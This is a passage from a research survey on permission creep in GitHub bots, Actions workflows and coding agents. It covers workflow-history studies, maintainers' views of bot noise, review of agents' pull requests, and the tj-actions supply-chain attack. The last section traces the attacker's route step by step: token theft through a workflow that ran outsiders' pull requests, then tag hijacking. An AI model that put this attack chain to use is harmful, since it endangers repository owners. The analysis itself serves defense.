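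Expiry after each step also depended on information that a real system lacks, because the researchers knew in advance what each step needed and what would come later. Their tasks had no branches or retries and never needed a permission again after its first use. A coding agent that finds a failing test may have to push a second time, and a system that had already withdrawn the permission would have to grant it again. Yu and colleagues therefore present step-by-step expiry as an upper bound on what such a system could achieve.

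### Short-lived tokens and lasting permissions

A GitHub Actions workflow token expires when its job ends, so a count of leftover permissions after the job would be zero. But the next run gets a new token with the same permissions. Nothing in the process that Benedetti and colleagues traced depends on which permissions earlier runs used, so a permission can go unused for hundreds of runs and still be in the next token.

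Suppose a workflow runs once a week and comments on pull requests. After week 20, a maintainer replaces the commenting step with one that writes to the log, but nobody edits the permissions block. By the end of the year, GitHub has issued 32 tokens with a permission to comment that the workflow no longer needs. Each token expired by the end of its job, but an attacker who took over a step in any of those runs could have used that permission.

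Apps also combine short-lived credentials with lasting permissions. GitHub (2026) classes the workflow token as a type of App installation token, the temporary credential an App uses to act on its own behalf. A personal access token, by contrast, includes its permissions, so they end if it expires.

For repositories, it makes more sense to measure creep over weeks or file revisions than over the steps of one run. Yu and colleagues' definitions still work if a month replaces a step, but their formula requires knowing what the program will need later, which nobody knows in a live project.

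### What workflow histories show

The largest body of evidence on how permissions change comes from Rostami Mazrae, Decan and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of the Evolution of GitHub Actions Workflows*. They started with 267,955 workflow histories from 49,258 public repositories, each with at least 300 stars and 300 commits. They dropped every history that contained an invalid file, which left 236,775 histories covering August 2019 to August 2025. They then used a program to compare each version of a file with the previous one and list every line added, removed or modified.

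Additions made up 81.6% of the changes to permissions, both in blocks that apply to a whole workflow and in blocks that apply to one job. The researchers counted 26,410 additions at workflow level and 25,708 at job level, somewhat more than their percentages imply, perhaps because one new block can list several scopes. By comparison, additions made up only about a quarter of all changes to workflow files.

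Adding a line to a permissions block does not necessarily add access, so this pattern of adding permissions and seldom removing them does not by itself show creep. The effect of an added line depends on what the token could do before the edit, as these examples show.

| Edit | Type of change | Effect on the token |
|---|---|---|
| Add `contents: read` to a file with no block, where the default is write access | Addition | Narrower |
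| Add `issues: write` to an existing block | Addition | Wider |
| Change `contents: write` to `contents: read` | Modification | Narrower |
| Delete `issues: write` from a block that lists other scopes | Removal | Narrower |
| Delete the whole block, where the default is write access | Removal | Wider |

The first example was probably common. Files written before GitHub introduced the permissions block started without one, and many of them ran with write access by default. At workflow level, authors most often added `contents: read`. Adding that line to a file with no block removes all write access, because GitHub sets every unlisted scope to none.

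At job level, authors added a wider range of scopes, including `contents: write`, `pull-requests: write` and `id-token: write`, which lets a job prove its identity to outside services. Some of these edits must have widened access, but others may have narrowed it. A job with `contents: write` in its own block loses every other scope it had by default. An author may also have moved a write permission from the whole workflow to the one job that needs it, which the comparison program would record as an addition at job level.

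Rostami Mazrae and colleagues think the additions show that workflow authors start from the defaults and gradually refine them, in line with least privilege. At least at workflow level, that explanation fits the figures better than permission creep does. It is still an inference, because the researchers did not report the token's permissions before and after each edit, and the workflow file does not show the repository's default setting.

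Even a count limited to edits that widened access would not measure creep. If a job gains `issues: write` together with a step that posts to issues, the job needs the new permission. Creep begins only when someone later removes the step but leaves the permission, and a count of permission edits would miss this because the permissions didn't change.

The same dataset does show that projects have many opportunities to miss a needed permission update. Changes to steps made up 70.1% of all changes, against 0.8% for permissions. Most edits to the actions that steps call were routine version updates, but 14.8%, or roughly 190,000, replaced one action with another. Any of these replacements could have changed the permissions the job needed. Projects also replaced an action with their own commands in 7,230 cases, and did the reverse in 9,827.

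Projects may plausibly fail to remove unneeded permissions because these cause no errors. When a step lacks a permission it needs, by contrast, its request fails and somebody has an incentive to fix the file. However, projects sometimes delete whole workflow files, which ends the permissions those files granted. Rostami Mazrae and colleagues counted 68,083 deleted files, 29% of which had existed for less than a month. Their published counts do not show how far such deletions offset missed removals.

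### What a decisive study would measure

A decisive study would follow the same repositories for several years and record each month which scopes each bot or workflow held and which it used. Researchers could then sort the unused scopes by whether the program had used them earlier, used them later or never used them.

If creep occurs, programs would accumulate scopes they no longer use as they get older. If most unused scopes had never been used, the problem would be broad initial grants, and reviews at installation would help more than expiry dates. The study should also measure the time between a scope's last use and its removal. Creep would hardly matter if projects usually removed scopes within a few weeks, but it would matter a great deal if they removed them only when deleting the whole workflow or App.

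The last months of any such study would be hard to interpret, because a program may still use a permission that has been idle for months. The researchers would need to leave a long follow-up period at the end and check whether a longer one changed the result. They would also have to ask maintainers about a sample of cases, because they could not tell from logs whether a permission was kept for emergencies or forgotten, or whether anyone reads a bot's reports. They should record when a project switches to a different program or model, so that they do not mistake an increase in capability for an increase in permissions.

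A simpler study could use workflow files alone. Researchers could look for edits that remove the last step needing a certain scope, and check whether the author narrows the permissions block in the same edit, later or never. They could compare this with how quickly authors add a scope after introducing a step that needs it. If authors add scopes much faster than they remove them, that would be good evidence of creep. To estimate which scopes each step needs, researchers could use a knowledge base like the one Moazen and colleagues used, though its gaps would limit the sample. The study would also be limited to files with a permissions block, which most of the files that Abrokwah and Ghaleb sampled lacked.

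### What the available data cover

The data on agentic workflows comes closest to what is needed. *GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues, 2026) contains 15,928 histories of workflow files that ran a coding agent at some point, from 6,345 repositories. The histories run from July 2023 to October 2026. For files in GitHub's own agentic format, which 506 of the repositories had used, the dataset lists the permissions in each revision. A researcher could therefore trace the permissions granted over time, but the dataset doesn't record what the agents did with them.

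Many of the other files contain little information for tracing permission changes. Among workflows triggered when someone opens an issue or posts a comment, 85% restrict who can trigger them, but only 19% state the token's permissions. The rest use the repository's default permissions.

For the other half of the comparison, *GH-AWTrace* (Khelifi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gathered 562,877 execution logs from agentic workflows. The logs can show an agent's tool calls, the requests that a rule blocked and the comments the agent posted, so researchers can work out at least some of the permissions it used. But GitHub deletes public logs after at most 90 days and records of the runs after 400. The logs therefore cover only June 23 to September 21, 2026, and come from 6,040 of the 25,014 workflows in the dataset. Half of those 6,040 have 16 logs or fewer.

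Researchers could match the two datasets for repositories that appear in both. That would give a better snapshot than most, showing whether agents used their permissions during one summer. To observe creep, though, researchers would have to download logs at least every 90 days for years.

Ogenrwot and colleagues estimate that 44% of repositories that adopt agentic workflows drop all their detectable ones within a year. The true share may be lower, because a project that moved its agent to a shared file elsewhere would appear to have dropped it. Deleting a workflow file ends its access to the workflow token, but it does not uninstall an App or revoke a personal token that the agent also used. These repositories would be a good place to look for leftover access if their owners let researchers see the settings.

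Edits to agentic workflow files suggest that the settings and the task often change separately. Khelifi and colleagues examined 8,575 changes to these files, of which 44.8% affected only the settings, 37.8% only the instructions and 17.3% both. The settings-only share rose from 36.7% in the first month to 71.7% in the fourth. But the settings include schedules, models and tools as well as permissions, and the researchers did not count edits to permissions separately. An edit to the instructions alone can make permissions stale, but it can also just correct a typo.

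Developers' configuration files for coding agents outside GitHub Actions are even less informative. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) found explicit permissions in 31 of 6,145 such files, or 0.5%, compared with 33.4% of ordinary workflow files. The agent files had a median age of four months, compared with 17 for workflows. *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* (2026) proposes using its data to study how developers restrict agents over time, but does not report such a study.

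Papers on agent security sometimes assume that permission creep happens. Rathee, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pincer* that the policy files of coding agents become too permissive because users grant permissions under a deadline and rarely revoke them. They give this as their reason for building a system that manages permissions automatically, but they do not measure how much unused permission these files contain.

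*Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) gives some evidence on how often agents propose wider access. It examines pull requests to the files that define a project's servers, networks and access rules, so the permissions belong to the systems those files create, not to the agents. An estimated 14.2% of pull requests by agents working under another account's name broadened permissions, compared with 9.5% by agents working openly under their own names, 9.8% by people and 0.2% by conventional bots. The difference between agents and people was too uncertain to count as established. The study did not follow the permissions after the merge, so it does not show whether the need for them later disappeared.

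No comparable dataset seems to exist for GitHub Apps and personal tokens, and outsiders could not easily build one. GitHub is in the best position to do the study because it stores the scopes of every installation and token and checks each request against them.

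## How maintainers perceive and supervise bots

GitHub has the records that could reveal permission creep, but maintainers decide whether a bot keeps its permissions, so what they notice about the bot matters. In interviews, they complain mostly about noise, meaning bot output they find distracting, repetitive or overwhelming, and almost never about permissions. Two likely reasons are that an unused permission has no visible effect and that researchers have rarely asked about permissions.

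In 2019 and 2020, projects merged bots' pull requests about half as often as people's, and people rarely commented on the bots' requests. It is unclear how much of this is due to careful review and how much to inattention.

### How bots become noise

For *Don't Disturb Me* (2021), Wessel, Wiese and colleagues interviewed 21 people about bots on pull requests. Eighteen maintained projects that used bots, and three had only contributed to such projects. Noise was the most common of the 25 challenges the researchers identified, raised by 12 people, and they centred their theory of how bots disrupt a project on it. The table lists the theory's stages and the number of interviewees who raised each point.

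| Stage | What interviewees described |
|---|---|
| Cause | The bot's design (4), a failure (4), an unforeseen problem after installation (3), problems in developing the bot (3) |
| Behaviour | Actions that are too frequent or badly timed (8), long messages (5), tasks nobody requested or wanted (4) |
| Perception as noise | Worse with several bots in one repository (8); also depends on the project's standards (3) and the developer's experience (3) |
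| Overload | More notifications and information than people can follow (7) |
| Effect | Disrupted conversations (6), disrupted work (5) |
| Response | Changing the bot's settings, redesigning it or no longer watching the repository (6) |

When the stale bot restarts after a failure, it posts all the comments it missed and closes every pull request due for closing, so people get a burst of notifications. A newly installed stale bot has a similar effect, because it comments on every inactive pull request. One maintainer said that the project wanted this, but that it was still a lot of noise for everyone watching the repository.

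When bots post many comments, people miss comments from colleagues or spend time checking whether a notification came from a person or a bot. One interviewee reported wasting five minutes working out that a message was spam. Another described a repository where 30 bots commented independently. Reactions also vary with experience, and a long automated message that annoys an experienced maintainer may help a newcomer.

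None of the responses in the table necessarily changes a bot's permissions. A maintainer who turns off a bot's comments leaves its access unchanged. One who stops watching the repository is also less likely to notice what the bot does there.

Ten of the interviewees checked the finished theory and agreed with it, apart from small adjustments, so it is probably a good account of their experience. But it can't show how common the problem is. Wessel and colleagues looked for participants partly among people who had posted about bots and in projects that used at least three bots, and such people may have stronger views than most.

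### Mediator bots

One proposed remedy for noise is a bot that mediates between a team and its other bots. For *Bots for Pull Requests* (2022), Wessel, Abdellatif and colleagues held design sessions with 32 practitioners. Each watched an animation set about ten years in the future, in which a maintainer's bots overwhelm her team, and then described how such a mediator could work.

The researchers sorted the ideas into 22 strategies, 20 for the mediator bot and two for GitHub's interface. The two most popular, with 11 participants each, were to summarize bot comments and to show them separately from the human conversation. Others were to merge all bot comments into one (9), sort them by their relevance to the task (9) and hold notifications until a developer is idle (7).

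Fifteen of the participants later reviewed a prototype, and 14 expected to use such a design if it became available. They had helped to invent it, so this is weak evidence that others would want it. They also said that with the bots' comments in a separate tab, people could lose track of what had triggered the comments, and newcomers might not realize that bots were there. Ten participants wanted links to the bot comments in the main conversation, and four wanted the summary moved there.

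In *Together or Apart?*, Ribeiro, Nascimento and colleagues built FunnelBot, a mediator that collects other bots' output into one comment, sorted by category. They tested it with 25 students on a project that was new to them. Thirteen students first examined a pull request with separate bot comments, and 12 first examined the same one with FunnelBot. Each group then switched formats for a second pull request.

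After trying both formats, 18 of the 25 students said that FunnelBot was the faster way to find information. Their ratings after the first pull request, when they had seen only one format, were less favourable to FunnelBot. The two groups differed significantly on only one of eight questions. Three of the 12 FunnelBot users thought the bots provided unnecessary information, compared with none of the 13 students who saw separate comments. With eight questions, one such difference could easily arise by chance. The comparison also relies on students' opinions rather than measured speed.

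FunnelBot lets a project choose which bots' responses appear on a pull request, but it doesn't limit what those bots can do to the repository. A mediator like FunnelBot could make supervision harder by hiding activity that would have reminded a maintainer that a bot was still installed. Neither study tested whether this happens.

### When developers trust a bot's changes

Erlenhov and colleagues also heard about noise in their interviews, and some people had stopped paying attention to bots that posted too often. One interviewee preferred bots that wait until code review to suggest changes, because by then the developer is ready for feedback. At one company, one bot opened tasks for upcoming work and another soon closed them for inactivity.

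The interviewees had few worries about bots that restart a server or rerun a test. They were more cautious about bots that change code or need to understand the system, and they described several conditions for trusting them:

- The project has thorough tests. A security architect would trust bots to do most things in a fully tested project.
- The bot rarely makes a wrong change. One engineer preferred a bot that misses some problems, because people can fix those by hand.
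- The bot acts alone only below a set level of risk. One developer wanted software to estimate the risk of each operation and leave the riskier ones to people.

The last condition is the closest to a limit on permissions, but that developer proposed that the software estimate the risk itself, whereas GitHub enforces a permission regardless of what the bot's code does. The other two conditions concern the quality of the bot's work. Tests that catch a faulty change would not show that the bot's token could also publish a package.

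Trust can also weaken supervision. The engineer who preferred cautious bots said that colleagues had stopped questioning the bots' proposals. The team used bots specifically for changes that a person should think about before accepting, but people often just assumed the bot was right. This is one person's observation, but it suggests that a bot may get less review the longer it works without trouble.

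Another interviewee valued a bot because it bypassed an access control. From the cinema, for example, this engineer could ask it in a chat for screenshots and data from behind the company's firewall without using the company's secure connection. Erlenhov and colleagues list this as a productivity benefit. Users can therefore experience broad access as a convenience, even where a security team would want to restrict it.

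### Preferences about autonomy

In *Autonomy Is An Acquired Taste* (2023), Ghorbani, Cassee and colleagues studied how independently developers want bots to act. They interviewed 12 developers from four open-source communities and then surveyed 56 people. Respondents saw pairs of invented pull-request conversations side by side and said which version they preferred. In two pairs, the bot offered a fix unprompted in one version and waited for a developer to request it in the other. The other two pairs compared a factual tone with a friendly one.

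In both autonomy pairs, 31 of the 56 people preferred the bot that waited, while 19 in one pair and 15 in the other preferred the bot that started by itself. People preferred the friendly tone by 39 to 13 in one pair but only by 28 to 23 in the other. Those who used GitHub more than once a month were evenly split on autonomy, while less frequent users more strongly preferred a bot that waited.

The survey compared different people at one time, so it does not show that developers come to like autonomy as they gain experience, which is what the title suggests. Experience with bots in particular made no detectable difference. The sample was also far from typical of maintainers, since 34 of the 56 respondents were students and only ten named a bot they had used. In both autonomy pairs, the project rejected the bot's fix, which might have put some people off the more independent version, though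 none gave this as a reason.

In this study, autonomy means whether the bot or a person starts an action, which is separate from the bot's permissions. A bot that waits for a command can have write access to all the code, and one that starts by itself may only be able to label issues. The survey therefore can't show how much access developers would want either kind of bot to have.

### What happens to bots' pull requests

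The largest comparison of bots' and people's pull requests is *Bots Don't Mind Waiting, Do They?* (Wyrich, Ghit and colleagues, 2021). It covers 20.6 million pull requests from January 2019 to May 2020, with a gap of about six months in the data. Bots created about a third of them.

| | People's pull requests | Bots' pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 13,770,280 | 6,853,040 |
| Merged | 72.53% | 37.38% |
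| With at least one human comment | 23.36% | 2.22% |
| Average time to first human response | 13 minutes | 12.3 hours |
| Average time to merge, when a person merged it | 14 minutes | 10.09 hours |

Waiting times varied so much within each group that the differences between bots and people, although they look large, count as small effects. The gap was 0.13 standard deviations for time to merge and 0.06 for time to first response. Some people may also have merged their own pull requests almost at once, which a bot without permission to merge can't do. The size of the changes does not explain the bots' delay, because bots added 673 lines on average and people 4,280.

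The merge rates differ widely, but they cover different kinds of work. Most of the bots' pull requests updated dependencies, while people's were more varied. Dependabot's two accounts created 62% of the bots' pull requests. Dependabot also closes its own pull requests when they become obsolete, and these count as unmerged although nobody rejected them. The bots' 37.38% merge rate therefore largely reflects one tool, and it probably understates how often maintainers accept a bot's change when they consider it.

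### Scrutiny or neglect

Maintainers might merge fewer of the bots' changes because they review them carefully and reject the bad ones, or because they ignore them. The scarcity of comments suggests neglect. So does an earlier case study that Wyrich and colleagues describe, in which a bot proposed code clean-ups to a team of students for 41 days. The students found the bot useful, but few felt responsible for it, and unlike a human author, it could not press a teammate for a review. Some of its pull requests stayed open for a week or more.

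Wyrich and colleagues partly attribute this to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people to feel less obliged to act when others could do so. But a maintainer can also read a one-line version update and decide against it without commenting, so a low number of comments doesn't prove neglect.

The merge rate cannot settle the question, because a neglectful maintainer may leave a pull request open or merge it without reading it. Some projects also let a bot do the merging. When bots merged other bots' pull requests, they took 12 seconds on average, so a person can hardly have reviewed the change in that time. The following evidence would help more:

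| Evidence | Sign of scrutiny | Sign of neglect |
|---|---|---|
| Who closes unmerged pull requests | A person who has read the change | The bot itself, or a stale bot |
| Activity before a merge | Somebody opens the changed files | Nobody opens them |
| Response to planted faults | People reject faulty changes much more often than sound ones | They treat both alike |

The strongest test would be to give consenting maintainers a set of similar changes in a test project, some with planted faults, and vary whether each change is labeled as coming from a bot or a person. If the label changed how many faults maintainers caught, it would be affecting their attention. If it changed only how many sound changes they accepted, that would suggest a bias against bots. People who know they are in an experiment may pay more attention than usual, so records of who opened which files would also help. Outsiders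 can't see those records, but GitHub may have them.

### How maintainers receive agents' pull requests

Most studies of agents' pull requests use AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 repositories, according to *VeeReview* (2026). *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) points out that AIDev does not separate agents that acted autonomously from those that a person told to act. Many of these pull requests may therefore involve a developer who wants the change, which is rarely true of a dependency update.

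Projects merge agents' pull requests more often than they merged those of the older bots. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports that repositories with at least 500 stars merged 61% of agents' closed pull requests (6,774 of 11,048). *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) gives acceptance rates of 61.6% for Devin, 68.0% for GitHub Copilot and 74.5% for Cursor, but notes that the data for each agent cover different periods. Acceptance rates can be lower in samples limited to one kind of work. For example, *VeeReview* cites a study in which projects rejected 46.41% of agents' proposed fixes.

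The amount of human review is harder to establish. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 agent pull requests in repositories with at least 100 stars. They found no recorded review for 61.4%, reviews only by other agents for about 23% and some human participation in 15.9%.

Those figures reflect the repositories more than any special neglect of agents. In repositories where the dataset also had pull requests by people, 28.9% of agents' pull requests had no recorded review, compared with 34.5% of people's. Human participation was almost equal, at 30.1% and 30.8%. In the remaining repositories, 74% of agents' pull requests had no recorded review. Duma and colleagues also note that a maintainer may inspect a change without leaving a comment.

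Among pull requests that were reviewed, people alone reviewed 25.2% of the human-written ones but only 8.1% of the agent-written ones. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' work were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a failing check, so counting human comments overstates how often people evaluate an agent's code.

Different definitions can produce very different results from the same dataset. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* classifies 89% of its 11,048 pull requests as reviewed by humans, compared with the other study's 15.9%. Its higher star threshold and focus on closed pull requests are unlikely to explain the whole gap, so the two studies probably count different things as human involvement.

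Review of agents' pull requests has also become more common. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the share of agents' pull requests without any review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, close to the 14% for people's. The study calculates a rate for each project before combining them, so a few huge projects can't dominate the result. Agents do much of the reviewing, so people may not be reviewing more. In every month, the median merged pull request by an agent was also merged faster than the median one by a person. Agents' pull requests therefore don't face the long waits that older bots' did, perhaps because the person who asked for a change is ready to merge it.

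*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) gives the best evidence on whether maintainers scrutinize or neglect agents' pull requests. It compares pull requests by agents, almost all of them by Devin, with pull requests by people in the same five repositories. Projects merged 41% of the agents' pull requests and 80% of the people's. Somebody other than the author reviewed or commented on 89% of the agents' and 95% of the people's, so simple neglect can't explain the gap. But a third party approved only 35% of the agents' pull requests, compared with 53% of the people's. Projects merged nearly all the approved pull requests in both groups.

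The study therefore places the gap at the approval step, but its figures suggest that approval explains only part of it. Projects approved 35% of the agents' pull requests and merged 95% of those, or about 33% of the total. They merged another 8% without a third party's approval. For people's pull requests, about 51% were merged with approval and 29% without it. More than half of the 39-point gap in merge rates therefore comes from the larger share of people's pull requests that were merged without anyone else's approval. Many of these people probably had write access and merged their own changes.

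Agent pull requests are rejected for mixed reasons too. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites an earlier study that found most rejected ones were abandoned by reviewers, duplicated other work, or failed builds or tests. It cites another that found maintainers closed most rejected ones without commenting on any specific line. An overall rejection rate therefore combines neglect by reviewers with good reasons to reject a change, such as a failed test.

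Agents have also brought a new kind of noise from people outside the project. In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular repositories for pull requests that maintainers had flagged as "AI slop", meaning low-quality generated work. They found 1,786 in 76 repositories, with two projects accounting for 42% of them. Maintainers flagged 62 of the pull requests opened in January 2026 and 335 of those opened in July.

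The count includes only pull requests whose label or title mentions slop or a similar term, so it misses any that maintainers closed without such a mark. Maintainers gave no reason for most of their decisions. Some of the reasons they gave were concrete, such as a failed build, and others were just an impression that the work looked AI-generated.

How many notifications a program produces is a poor guide to its permissions. An outsider can open a pull request without write access to the project, so removing permissions would do little against slop. But an App that can change all of a project's code may never produce a notification.

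### Whether maintainers complain about permissions

In their interview study, Wessel and colleagues discuss 24 of the 25 challenges in the text. None of the 24 is that a bot has more access than it needs. The closest are these:

| Challenge | Interviewees | What it concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusive bots | 5 | Bots that alter people's commits or pull requests, or send changes to projects that did not ask for them |
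| Malicious intent | 2 | Bots that could, for example, merge a security vulnerability into the code |
| Restricted bot actions | 2 | Things that GitHub does not let bots do |

The complaints about intrusive bots concern changes that people saw, such as a bot splitting a developer's long line of code. Of the three concerns, only the one about malicious bots is clearly about security. The last row is a complaint that bots can do too little.

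Wessel and colleagues recommend that each bot have a page explaining what it can do in each repository, and that maintainers be able to pause it easily. They took the idea partly from Wikipedia, which has formal rules for bots. Such a page would help maintainers see a bot's access, but the recommendation came from the researchers, not from an interviewee's complaint about permissions.

The later work on noise covers permissions even less. None of the 22 strategies in the design study by Wessel and colleagues limits a bot's access to the repository, and security appears only as a possible heading for sorting bot comments. The strategy closest to a limit would stop bots from repeating themselves. *Guidelines for Developing Bots for GitHub*, by Wessel, Zaidman and colleagues, offers seven guidelines for bot developers and two recommendations for platforms. None of these calls for narrower permissions,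 and the recommendations present GitHub's restrictions on bots as a problem to overcome.

Maintainers' silence about permissions is weak evidence of what they think, because the researchers were asking about other things. The 2021 interviews were about interaction on pull requests, the design sessions started from the problem of noise, and Ghorbani and colleagues asked how bots should behave. A maintainer who worried about permissions might have had no occasion to mention it.

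Even so, we should expect few complaints, because people complain about what they notice, and an unused permission causes no comments or broken builds. The deployment service that Wu described had such a permission. But out-of-date information can be visible if a bot acts on it. One interviewee described a reviewer-suggestion bot that, once installed, began notifying a maintainer who had left the project.

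This argument applies to permissions that a program already has and does not use. Maintainers may see a request for new access, such as when a GitHub App's developer asks for more permissions or a coding agent asks for approval before it acts. They can also look up an App's permissions in their settings, but nothing prompts them to do so.

Maintainers may instead know about the excess permissions and judge the risk too small to be worth their time, or they may fear that removing a permission will break something. To test these explanations, researchers could ask a small group of maintainers to list from memory what each of their bots can do, compare the answers with the settings, and show them the differences. If most were surprised and removed the excess, that would suggest they hadn't known about it. If they already knew, or still left it in place, a reminder would do little, and projects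 would need an easier and safer way to remove permissions.

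## How repository bots fail and what their permissions add to the damage

An unused permission may have no visible effect for years and then make a failure much worse. Repository bots fail for three main reasons, and the benefit of narrower permissions depends on the reason.

| Cause of failure | Main example | Effect of narrower permissions |
|---|---|---|
| The bot does its job badly | A stale bot closes pull requests that people still want | Usually none, because the bot needs the permission it misuses |
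| An attacker takes over a component that a workflow runs | The tj-actions compromise of March 2025 | Could have stopped the attack from spreading, but would not have protected secrets such as cloud keys |
| GitHub fails to enforce its own limits | The GitHub App token bug of 2022 | Would have limited the possible damage, but not prevented the failure |

The tj-actions attack is the best-documented case. It spread through personal tokens, at least two of which probably had more access than they needed. Most of the leaked credentials were workflow tokens, which all the steps of a job share, but these caused no known damage.

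### Stale bots that close too much

Maintainers mention noise more than any other failure, but a stale bot can also close work that people still want. In *Understanding the Helpfulness of Stale Bot for Pull-based Development*, Khatoonabadi, Costa and colleagues (2023) studied 20 large projects that had used the bot for at least a year. They compared the 12 months before adoption with the 12 months after, and estimated what would have happened if the earlier trends had continued.

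| Outcome after adoption | Difference from the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| Pull requests closed without merging, first month | 15% more |
| Pull requests closed without merging, by the end of the year | 10% fewer |
| Pull requests merged, by the end of the year | 24% fewer |
| Wait for a first review, merged pull requests | 21% shorter |
| Active contributors each month | 14% fewer |

The drop in contributors is the most worrying result, and the researchers suggest that frustration with the bot may explain it. But the study had no comparison group of projects without the bot, and a popular project's growth can slow for many reasons. Maintainers may also adopt a stale bot because they are already struggling to keep up. On the other hand, the study left out projects that gave up on the bot within a year, which may have had the worst experiences. It also did not count how often the bot closed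 something that maintainers wanted to keep.

The bot's activity depended mostly on its settings. The Solana project's bot marked a pull request as stale after 15 days without activity and closed it a week later. It closed 30.5% of the project's open pull requests in an average month. The nixpkgs project had by far the largest backlog, but its bot waited 180 days and then only gave a warning. Across the 20 projects, the bot tended to be more active where the waiting time was shorter (a correlation of −0.79), while backlog size made no significant difference.

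These limits are settings rather than permissions. Write access to pull requests covers commenting, labelling and closing, so a project can't use GitHub's permission scopes to let a bot warn but not close. Narrower permissions therefore wouldn't have prevented wrongful closures by a bot whose job includes closing pull requests. They would still limit the harm from a worse malfunction, because a stale bot can't damage code it has no write access to. Maintainers can also reopen a wrongly closed pull request, although its author may have left by then.

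A better rule for when a bot acts can help in cases where narrowing its permissions can't. In *Extending the team with a project-specific bot*, Zimmermann, Coolen and colleagues (2021) explain that the Coq project's bot closes only pull requests that have conflicted with the main code for more than 30 days, and that it first gives a warning and waits another 30 days. Some inactive pull requests stay open as a result.

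The same bot merges pull requests when a maintainer asks, so it needs write access to the code. Before merging, it checks that the person is an authorized maintainer and that the change meets the project's rules on labels, reviews and target branches. If the authorization check failed, a stranger might be able to get code merged by leaving a comment. Narrowing the bot's permissions enough to prevent this would also stop it from merging. One developer told Wessel and colleagues that contributors misused an auto-merge bot because they didn't understand how automatic merging works on GitHub.

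### Dependency updates that break the code

A dependency bot can propose a new version of a library that doesn't work with the project's code. *BUMP* (2024) collects 571 such updates, all of which broke the build, 76% of them during compilation or testing. A project that runs its build before merging would have caught them. Because the collection includes only failed builds, it can't be used to estimate how often updates break something or how many cause faults that no test catches.

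Reading the proposed change may not help much either. *I depended on you and you broke me* (2023) traced 57.8% of the breaking changes it studied in JavaScript packages to indirect dependencies, the libraries that a project's own libraries rely on.

Bad updates also make developers less willing to accept good ones. *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (He, He and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier research on Greenkeeper, a bot that has since shut down. Projects merged only 32% of its pull requests, and developers whose code had broken after one update became suspicious of later ones. Many of Greenkeeper's warnings about broken updates were false alarms caused by problems in the projects' own testing systems.

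He and colleagues then studied Dependabot in 1,823 projects and surveyed 131 developers. Projects became more up to date after adopting the bot, and developers were receptive to its pull requests. But the bot had opened a median of 204 pull requests per project, and 11.3% of the projects had dropped it for an alternative. To reassure developers, Dependabot shows a score for how often other projects' tests passed after the same update, but too few updates had a score for this to help much. In a sample of 93 projects, Erlenhov et al. found that 77% had tried more than one dependency bot, and that discussions about the bots often concerned noise or trouble understanding how they worked.

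A bad update does no harm to the code until it is merged, so it matters greatly whether the bot can merge its own proposals. GitHub's permission scopes can't prevent a dependency bot from doing this without also preventing it from proposing updates. The bot needs `contents: write` to put an update on a separate branch, and the same permission lets it change the main branch unless the project protects that branch with another rule.

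### The tj-actions compromise

The action tj-actions/changed-files, the second step in activeadmin's linting job, lists the files that a pull request changes. Workflows usually refer to an action by a version tag, such as `v47`, which the action's owner can move to different code. On March 14, 2025, an attacker moved all 361 of the action's tags to a malicious version, as Esler (2025) reported in *tj-action/changed-files GitHub action was compromised*. Workflows that used the tags then ran the attacker's code, which collected secrets from the machine's memory and printed them in the job's log. Anyone can read that log in a public repository.

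The leaked secrets included cloud access keys, personal GitHub tokens, private encryption keys and tokens for publishing JavaScript packages, according to *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025), an alert from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

More than 23,000 repositories used the action, but far fewer leaked anything. SC Media's *Thousands of GitHub repositories' secrets exposed by supply chain compromise* treated the 23,000 as the number that had leaked secrets. SC Media's later article, *GitHub Action supply chain attack less impactful than thought*, gave the security company Endor Labs' figure of 218. Daily Security Review's *GitHub Supply Chain Attack Exposes Secrets in 218 Repositories* explains how Endor Labs reached that figure. Another company, GitGuardian, made its own count.

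| | Endor Labs | GitGuardian |
|---|---|---|
| Referred to the action | 5,416 repositories | About 14,000 repositories |
| Ran it during the attack | 614 repositories | 1,104 workflows |
| Affected | 218 repositories leaked secrets | 276 workflows showed signs of the attack |

Many of the others escaped because they had run the action before the attacker changed the tags, or because they referred to a specific copy of its code rather than a tag. Both counts may be too low because, by the time GitGuardian looked, the owners of 237 repositories had deleted the logs of 256 runs, as security advisers had recommended.

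### How the attacker reached tj-actions

In *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack*, Gil, Hahami and colleagues traced the attack to SpotBugs, a tool that looks for errors in Java code. On November 28, 2024, a SpotBugs maintainer was having trouble with a workflow in one of the project's smaller repositories and gave it a personal access token as a workaround. The workflow also ran code from outsiders' pull requests and gave that code access to its secrets. Eight days later, the attacker used such a pull request to steal the token.

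The attacker waited until March 11, 2025, then used the token to add a new account to the main SpotBugs repository. Through that account, the attacker stole a second maintainer's personal token. This maintainer also worked on reviewdog, a group of code-review tools, and the token gave access to both projects. The attacker used it to replace a reviewdog action with an altered version, which stayed in place for nearly two hours. A tj-actions workflow ran the altered version and leaked the personal token of the tj-actions bot account, which could write to changed-files.

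The first target was agentkit, a project of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. On March 14 its workflow ran a malicious version of changed-files and leaked a token with write access to everything in the repository. Coinbase removed the workflow within an hour and a half, after an outside researcher warned the company, and later told Gil and colleagues that the attack had damaged none of its assets. Twenty minutes after the removal, the attacker moved all the changed-files tags.

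The attacker disguised the malicious change as the work of another bot, the dependency bot Renovate, and added it to one of Renovate's real pull requests. The repository then merged that pull request automatically. A human reviewer might have noticed something odd, but requiring human approval would probably not have stopped the attack, because the attacker already had write access and could have moved the tags without this merge.

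### Shared tokens and other secrets

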